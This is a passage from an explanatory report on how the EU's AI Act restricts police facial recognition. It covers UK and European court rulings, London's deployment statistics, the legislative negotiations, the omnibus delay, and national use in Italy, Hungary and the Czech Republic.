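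The judges did not have to consider proportionality after that, but did because they had heard full argument on it. A lower court had found that the two operations struck a fair balance. The police had used the cameras openly, for a limited time in a limited area, and had looked for particular people. The street operation led to two arrests, nobody was wrongly arrested, and the software discarded Bridges's data almost at once. His lawyer argued that the lower court should also have weighed the effect on everyone else who walked past. The Court of Appeal disagreed, reasoning that the effect on each of them was as negligible as the effect on Bridges and that proportionality was "not a question of simple multiplication".

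This directly challenges the authorities' argument about scanning everyone to find a few. If each scan does almost no harm, 3 million scans may still not add up to serious harm. The EDPB, by contrast, regarded even a scan that the police delete immediately as a serious interference. The judges were considering one man's complaint about two operations, and accepted that it might be right to count everyone affected when someone challenges a general measure such as a policy or legislation. The AI Act is a measure of that kind, so although *Bridges* contradicts the view that no use can be proportionate, it doesn't show that a law allowing regular use would be. It also doesn't bind courts in the EU.

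In *Case of Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights dealt with a much more extreme use of facial recognition. Glukhin had travelled on the Moscow underground with a cardboard figure of another protester, without notifying the authorities of his demonstration. The police found pictures of him on Telegram and identified him within two days. They arrested him in the underground several days later, and a court convicted him of an administrative offence. Russia did not explain how the police had found him, and its law did not require them to record their use of facial recognition. The judges accepted that the police had used it both to identify him from the pictures and to locate him with live cameras.

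The judges unanimously found a violation of Article 8 because Russian law set no real limits on facial recognition, and Glukhin had protested peacefully and endangered nobody. They also said that using the technology to identify and arrest peaceful protesters could deter others from speaking or assembling. They quoted the EDPB's call for a ban among the relevant legal material but did not adopt it. They required "the highest level of justification" for live facial recognition and expressly left open whether facial recognition could be justified in general. Cocito (2024), in *Glukhin v. Russia*, likewise concluded that the court considered the technology highly intrusive but not inconsistent with fundamental rights.

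Each side can find support in the judgment. The authorities had said that identifying people from recorded images could threaten protest as much as live identification, and the court found both uses unjustified. But the court required a stronger justification for live use, which fits the Commission's decision to treat live identification more strictly. The court said little about the commuters whom the cameras also scanned, because the case concerned Glukhin, whom the police were looking for.

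Tracol complained that the police in both countries kept using facial recognition after losing in court. This criticism is fair for Russia. In South Wales, the judges had objected to the rules, not to every use of the technology, so continuing to use it did not in itself defy the court.

A British court ruled on the subject again in April 2026. Shaun Thompson, a community worker, and Silkie Carlo, the director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, challenged the policy of London's Metropolitan Police and lost on both grounds. But Holgate and Farbey (2026), in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*, emphasised that the claimants did not argue that live facial recognition was unlawful in principle and raised no question of proportionality. The two judges decided only whether the policy left too much to the discretion of individual officers. Page (2026), in *The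 legality of police live facial recognition policy*, noted that this narrow challenge left significant questions unanswered.

### Results from London

London now provides far more evidence on live facial recognition than anyone had in 2021. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports 962 arrests and ten false alerts from more than three million scans in the year to September 2025. Officers stopped six of the ten people wrongly flagged, spoke to each for less than five minutes, and arrested none. For the calendar year 2025, South East Londoner's *Live facial recognition* reports more than 3.5 million scans and 1,010 arrests, and the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition* reports 12 false alerts.

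The force also tested cameras on lampposts and other fixed structures in Croydon, south London, for six months. Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot* reports one false alert from that test. The British Transport Police had much less success at London railway stations. Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) reported in June that the cameras had scanned over 330,000 faces without a correct alert. By the end of the trial they had scanned more than half a million, still without an arrest, according to *Fraser Sampson questions British Transport Police Facial Recognition In London trial* (Carter, 2026).

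| Operation | Scans | Arrests | False alerts | Scans per arrest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metropolitan Police, year to September 2025 | Over 3 million | 962 | 10 | About 3,100 |
| Metropolitan Police, calendar year 2025 | Over 3.5 million | 1,010 | 12 | About 3,500 |
| Croydon, October 2025 to March 2026 | Over 470,000 | 173 | 1 | About 2,700 |
| British Transport Police, 2026 trial | Over 500,000 | 0 | 1 | No arrests |

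These figures weaken the argument based on false alerts. At the EDPB's quoted rate of 0.01%, three million scans would produce 300 false alerts, but the Metropolitan Police recorded ten. A false alert can still be unpleasant. In February 2024 the system confused Thompson with his brother, who was on the watchlist. Officers doubted the match but made Thompson prove his identity, and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give his fingerprints.

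The low error rate does not rule out bias. BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* reports that eight of the ten false alerts involved people from black ethnic backgrounds. The force replied that the sample was very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. Whether it is significant depends on the ethnic mix of the people who walked past the cameras. Chance alone would produce eight or more out of ten about 5% of the time if half of those people were black, but only about once in 2,400 times if a quarter were. The force also cites tests by the National Physical Laboratory, which found the software balanced across ethnic groups and sexes at the settings the police use.

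The software scores how similar two faces are, and the Metropolitan Police usually sets it to raise an alert only at a score of 0.64 or higher. A higher threshold reduces false alerts but lets more wanted people pass unnoticed, and a count of alerts and arrests doesn't include those people.

It is also unclear how many of the people arrested the police would have caught without the cameras. The cameras clearly helped in some cases. At the Notting Hill Carnival in August 2025, they picked out a man the courts had wanted for nearly ten years for harassing a woman. For most of the 962 arrests, there is no such evidence. Crime in Croydon fell by 10.5% compared with the same months a year earlier, according to UKPOL's *Met Police Says Facial Recognition Pilot Helped Arrest Wanted Offenders*. But nobody can tell how much of the fall was due to the cameras without comparing Croydon with a similar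 area that had none.

London's results are also weak evidence for the Commission's exceptions, because police there use the cameras more widely than the exceptions would allow. In July 2025 they stopped a convicted stalker to check that he was obeying a court order, and found that he was using a private browser that hid his search history, for which he went to prison. The Commission's draft would probably not have allowed the police to look for him, since they did not yet suspect him of a new offence. The force's published totals do not list missing children or prevented attacks separately, and those were the two cases in which von der Leyen's argument was strongest.

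In London, limited use has so far grown as the authorities feared. Gikay found only nine usable records of deployments there between February 2020 and July 2022, with nine probable arrests. The Metropolitan Police now scans millions of faces a year, although it never had to keep to a closed list of purposes like the Commission's. It planned to install fixed cameras in the West End and Soho by the end of 2026, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). Big Brother Watch wanted the police to stop until the UK Parliament had legislated.

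## How much of the ban became law, and what has happened since?

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, does not contain the general ban the two authorities wanted. It prohibits live identification by the police, with narrower exceptions than the Commission had proposed, and adds several bans the Commission had left out. Private companies can still identify people in public where data protection law allows it.

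### The negotiations

The European Parliament responded to the call within four months, passing a resolution on AI in criminal justice by 377 votes to 248 on 6 October 2021. The resolution repeated much of the authorities' list, including gait, fingerprints, DNA and voice, and asked for a permanent ban on recognising these features in publicly accessible spaces. But it asked only for a moratorium on police use of facial recognition to identify people, with an exception for identifying victims of crime. The resolution wasn't binding, but it showed that a majority wanted to go further than the Commission.

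The member states wanted more freedom for the police. On 6 December 2022, ministers adopted a position in the Council that also let police use live identification to protect critical infrastructure and no longer required a threat to be imminent. Ministers kept the list of 32 offences and let each country add others that carried a maximum sentence of at least five years. But they agreed with the authorities on social scoring, and extended that ban to private companies.

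Parliament came much closer to the joint opinion in its negotiating position of 14 June 2023, which passed by 499 votes to 28. It would have banned anyone from using live biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces, without exceptions. Only the police could have used biometric identification on recorded footage, and only with a judge's permission and in connection with a specific serious crime that had already taken place. Parliament also wanted to ban crime prediction based on profiling, the scraping of faces from the internet, and emotion recognition by police, border guards, employers and schools.

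Negotiators reached a deal late on 8 December 2023, after three days of talks. Parliament gave up the complete ban on live identification, the extension of that ban to private users, and the ban on emotion recognition by police and border guards. The member states accepted a list of offences half as long and most of Parliament's other new bans, though some were weakened.

One restriction was also loosened after the deal. Parliament had announced on 9 December that police could search recorded footage only for people convicted or suspected of a "serious crime", but the final text allows such searches for any criminal offence.

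### Live identification by the police

The ban is in Article 5(1)(h) of *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, the official text of the AI Act. As in the Commission's draft, it applies only to real-time use in publicly accessible spaces for law enforcement. Police may use such a system where strictly necessary for one of three purposes:

- **Victims and missing people.** They may search for specific victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, and for missing people.
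- **Threats.** They may act to prevent a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety. For terrorist attacks, the wording reprinted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5* also accepts a threat that is "genuine and foreseeable", so an attack need not be imminent.
- **Suspects.** They may locate or identify someone suspected of one of 16 kinds of offence that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years in the country concerned.

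The shorter list of offences only partly resolves the authorities' objection that there would always be enough suspects to justify the cameras. Legislators removed fraud, corruption, product piracy and forgery, but kept drug trafficking, armed robbery and grievous bodily injury, and a large city will still have suspects for those at any time. The exception for missing people, however, is wider than in the Commission's draft, because it covers adults and doesn't require a sign of a crime.

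Articles 5(2) to 5(7) set the conditions. The police may use the system only to confirm the identity of the person they are looking for, within limits on time, place and people. They must first assess the effect on fundamental rights and register the system in an EU database, although registration can wait in an emergency. As in the draft, a court or an independent administrative authority must approve each use, though the police can start first in an emergency. They must then request approval within 24 hours and, if it is refused, stop at once and delete all the data and results. They may not make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone based solely on the software's output.

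For each use, the police must also notify the national data protection authority and the market surveillance authority, which enforces the AI Act. These authorities report to the Commission every year, and the Commission publishes the totals. The 24-hour limit, the registration and the reporting were not in the Commission's draft. These additions make abuse easier to detect, but the cameras still scan everyone who walks past, which was the data protection authorities' main objection in 2021.

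The exceptions still apply only in countries that pass their own law, and those countries must now notify the Commission of it within 30 days. Denmark and Ireland have treaty opt-outs that exempt them from many of these rules in police matters. The Act doesn't apply to national security in any member state.

### Searches of recorded footage

Legislators treated delayed identification more leniently than live identification, although the authorities had seen no reason to. Article 26(10) lets police use it to look for a suspect or convicted person in the investigation of a specific offence. They need approval from a court or an administrative authority whose decisions a court can review, and they can ask for it up to 48 hours after starting. They need no approval for the first identification of a potential suspect if they rely on objective facts directly linked to the offence.

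That exemption covers the most common search, in which a detective tries to identify an unknown person in security camera footage. Even the EDPB thought such a search could be lawful. It is less clear whether Article 26(10) allows the search in the EDPB's example of the riot videos. The article prohibits "untargeted" searches that have no link to an offence, a threat of one, criminal proceedings or a missing person. Footage of a riot is linked to an offence, so the police could argue that they may search all of it. But they must also limit each use to what the investigation strictly needs, which counts against that argument.

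### The demands and the final law

The table compares the demands that EDPB and EDPS made in 2021 with the Act as adopted.

| Demand | Final law | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Ban live identification by police in public | Prohibited, with three exceptions that need a national law | Partly met |
| Ban identification from recorded footage | High-risk; police may search for suspects, usually with approval | Mostly refused |
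| Ban identification by private companies in public | High-risk; the GDPR decides whether it is lawful | Refused |
| Ban large-scale remote identification online | No general ban, but no untargeted scraping of faces to build databases | Partly met |
| Ban biometric categorisation on grounds of discrimination | Prohibited for inferring race, beliefs, union membership or sexual orientation; gender missing, police partly exempt | Partly met |
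| Ban emotion recognition, except for health or research | Prohibited at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons | Partly met |
| Ban all social scoring | Prohibited for public and private users if it leads to unjustified or unrelated harm | Mostly met |
| Ban prediction of offending | Prohibited if based solely on profiling or personality traits | Partly met |
| Make data protection authorities the supervisors | They, or equally independent bodies, supervise high-risk systems in policing, borders and justice | Partly met |

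The authorities had the most success on subjects other than the recognition of people in public, though even there the wording often leaves gaps. The ban on categorisation, as reprinted in *Article 5*, does not cover the "categorizing of biometric data in the area of law enforcement", so the police could argue that they may still sort suspects by race. The ban on scraping applies to software that creates or expands a database of faces, but it doesn't clearly stop anyone from searching an existing one.

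The word "solely" is the main limit on the ban on crime prediction. Police can still use a risk score to support an officer's assessment if that assessment already rests on facts linked to a crime. Parliament also wanted to ban predictions about where crime will happen, but the final law allows them.

### Guidelines and dates

The bans took effect on 2 February 2025, according to Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*. Two days later the European Commission published its official interpretation, *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). The guidelines are not binding, but they help define the "significant delay" that separates post from real-time identification. In general, a delay is significant at least when the person has probably left the place where they were filmed. Police who filmed a march and identified people while they were still marching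 would therefore be using the technology in real time, but if they waited until the evening, the looser rules for recorded footage would apply.

Those looser rules do not apply yet. They were due in August 2026, along with most other duties for high-risk systems, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay as part of its "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to simplify EU digital law. The AI part entered into force on 27 July 2026, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports. It delayed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for law enforcement, until 2 December 2027, according to *Italian AI Act decrees* (2026), a commentary by the Italian technology company noze.

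Article 26(10) is one of the postponed duties. Until it applies, the AI Act does not require police to get approval for searching recorded footage, although national law or the Law Enforcement Directive may. The wait could be longer for systems already in service. Under the Act as adopted, public authorities that use older high-risk systems have until August 2030 to comply, unless a system's design changes significantly before then.

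The delay also affects private identification, biometric categorisation and emotion recognition, as Biometric Update's *EU publishes Digital Omnibus leaving AI Act future uncertain* noted when the Commission made its proposal. A shop that scans its customers will have to follow only the GDPR for another 16 months. Another part of the package would amend the GDPR, including its definition of when data stops being personal.

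The amendments did not weaken the ban on live identification by police. They added two prohibitions to Article 5, covering sexual images made without consent and child abuse material, not biometric identification. These apply from 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026).

### Italy uses the exceptions

Police in Frankfurt began using live facial recognition around the main railway station in July 2025, under a law passed by the German state of Hesse. Sweden's government proposed a law that year to let its police use the technology. Italy has since passed national rules, which have been disputed.

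The Italian government's draft decree largely repeated the AI Act's exceptions for live identification. The dispute was about a different article, on existing security cameras. *EU warns Italy over facial recognition* (Magenta, 2026) reports that this article would have let police collect the biometric data of everyone passing through sensitive places, such as squares, stadiums and public events, and keep it for seven days in case someone committed a crime. The government argued that collecting the data and recognising people were two separate stages. In response to the controversy, a Commission spokesperson said that the EU did not want AI "to be used to monitor people's daily movements".

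Italy's data protection authority objected to the government's text on 14 July 2026. According to noze, the authority found that automatic biometric processing of everyone present did not seem consistent with Article 26(10), which allows targeted searches for suspects and convicted people. The government then changed the text. Under the new version, cameras may still record everyone, but the software may analyse faces only after a confirmed offence, and police must delete the images after seven days unless they need them for an investigation.

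This was a real gain for the authority, and it came from an article that did not yet apply. But the change leaves in place much of what the EDPB and EDPS feared in 2021. If someone breaks a window during a demonstration, the police will have a recording of the demonstrators and a legal reason to run facial recognition on it.

Italy's final decree took effect on 30 September 2026. NT+ Diritto's *Intelligenza artificiale, dal 30 settembre nuove regole su responsabilità e riconoscimento facciale* (2026) reports that police can identify people in real time in the permitted cases if they have judicial authorisation. The next day, McConvey's *Italy switches on real-time facial recognition as EU calculates risk to basic* (2026) described the technology as switched on.

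Italian police need a public prosecutor's approval to use facial recognition to prevent crimes, and a judge's approval to use it in investigations. Prosecutors in Italy belong to the judiciary, but that may not make them independent enough to give this approval. In a 2021 Estonian case, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a prosecutor who directs investigations is not independent enough to approve police access to phone location data, and the same argument could be made about facial recognition.

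A preventive authorisation lasts up to 15 days and the prosecutor can renew it, so it could allow the continuous use the data protection authorities warned about.

### Hungary and banned assemblies

Hungary went well beyond the exceptions. In March 2025, under Prime Minister Viktor Orbán, its parliament let police ban assemblies that showed homosexuality or transgender identity, such as Budapest Pride, and made it easier to fine people who attended anyway. The same amendments let police use automated facial recognition for any petty offence, according to a statement by six civil society organisations reported in HVG's *Civil szervezetek kérik a kormánytól és a parlamenttől a Pride megtartását ellehetetlenítő* (2026). The organisations thought the aim was obviously to scare people away from the Pride marches in Budapest and Pécs.

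Attending a banned march is not among the 16 offences listed in the AI Act, so identifying marchers live would be illegal. The ban on live identification would not apply if the police searched their recordings later, and the rules on recorded footage had not taken effect. The case closely resembles the protest that the data protection authorities used as an example in 2021.

Péter Magyar's government replaced Orbán's in May 2026. The police did not ban that year's Budapest Pride, but the facial recognition rule was still in force in June. The organisations asked parliament to restore the old law and then consult the public on which offences were serious enough to justify the technology.

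In October Hungary's parliament removed the anti-LGBTQ restrictions from the 2021 child protection law (Meduza, *Hungary’s parliament removes Viktor Orbán-era LGBTQ ‘propaganda’ restrictions from 2021 child protection*, 2026). Police had used those restrictions to ban the marches. A separate law governs facial recognition, and it is unclear whether parliament has changed it too. If it hasn't, police can still use the technology against people accused of other petty offences.

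### Enforcement

The ban's clearest effect so far has been in the Czech Republic. EDRi reported in September 2025 that police there had switched off the facial recognition cameras at Prague airport, and it credited the AI Act. The country had no national law using the exceptions, so the full ban applied.

Fines are unlikely to do much to enforce the ban on live identification, because it binds only the police and those acting for them, and each country decides whether its public authorities can be fined. The maximum fine for a prohibited practice is €35 million or, for a company, 7% of worldwide turnover if that is higher.

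Data protection law still applies to facial recognition on recorded images. The Austrian data protection authority ruled against the police after they compared a photograph from a protest with a database of more than 600,000 faces. An innocent person became the target of a criminal investigation, according to epicenter.works' *Austrian Data Protection Authority finds police's use of ex post facial recognition*. The organisation filed the complaint, so its account is not neutral, but the decision shows that a regulator can stop some of these searches without waiting for 2027.

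### The two authorities since the Act

Neither the EDPB nor the EDPS has publicly withdrawn the demand for a general ban, but their last prominent calls for it date from 2023, before the negotiators reached their deal. Since then they have concentrated on how the Act works in practice. In July 2024 the EDPB asked governments to put data protection authorities in charge of supervising high-risk AI in policing, borders and justice. In a January 2026 joint opinion on the digital omnibus, the two bodies expressed concern about the delay to the high-risk rules.

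Anu Talus, Finland's data protection ombudsman, succeeded Jelinek as chair of the EDPB in May 2023. Wiewiórowski's term as EDPS ended in December 2024, but he stayed in office because Parliament and the member states backed different candidates to replace him. Both were still in office when they issued the January 2026 opinion.
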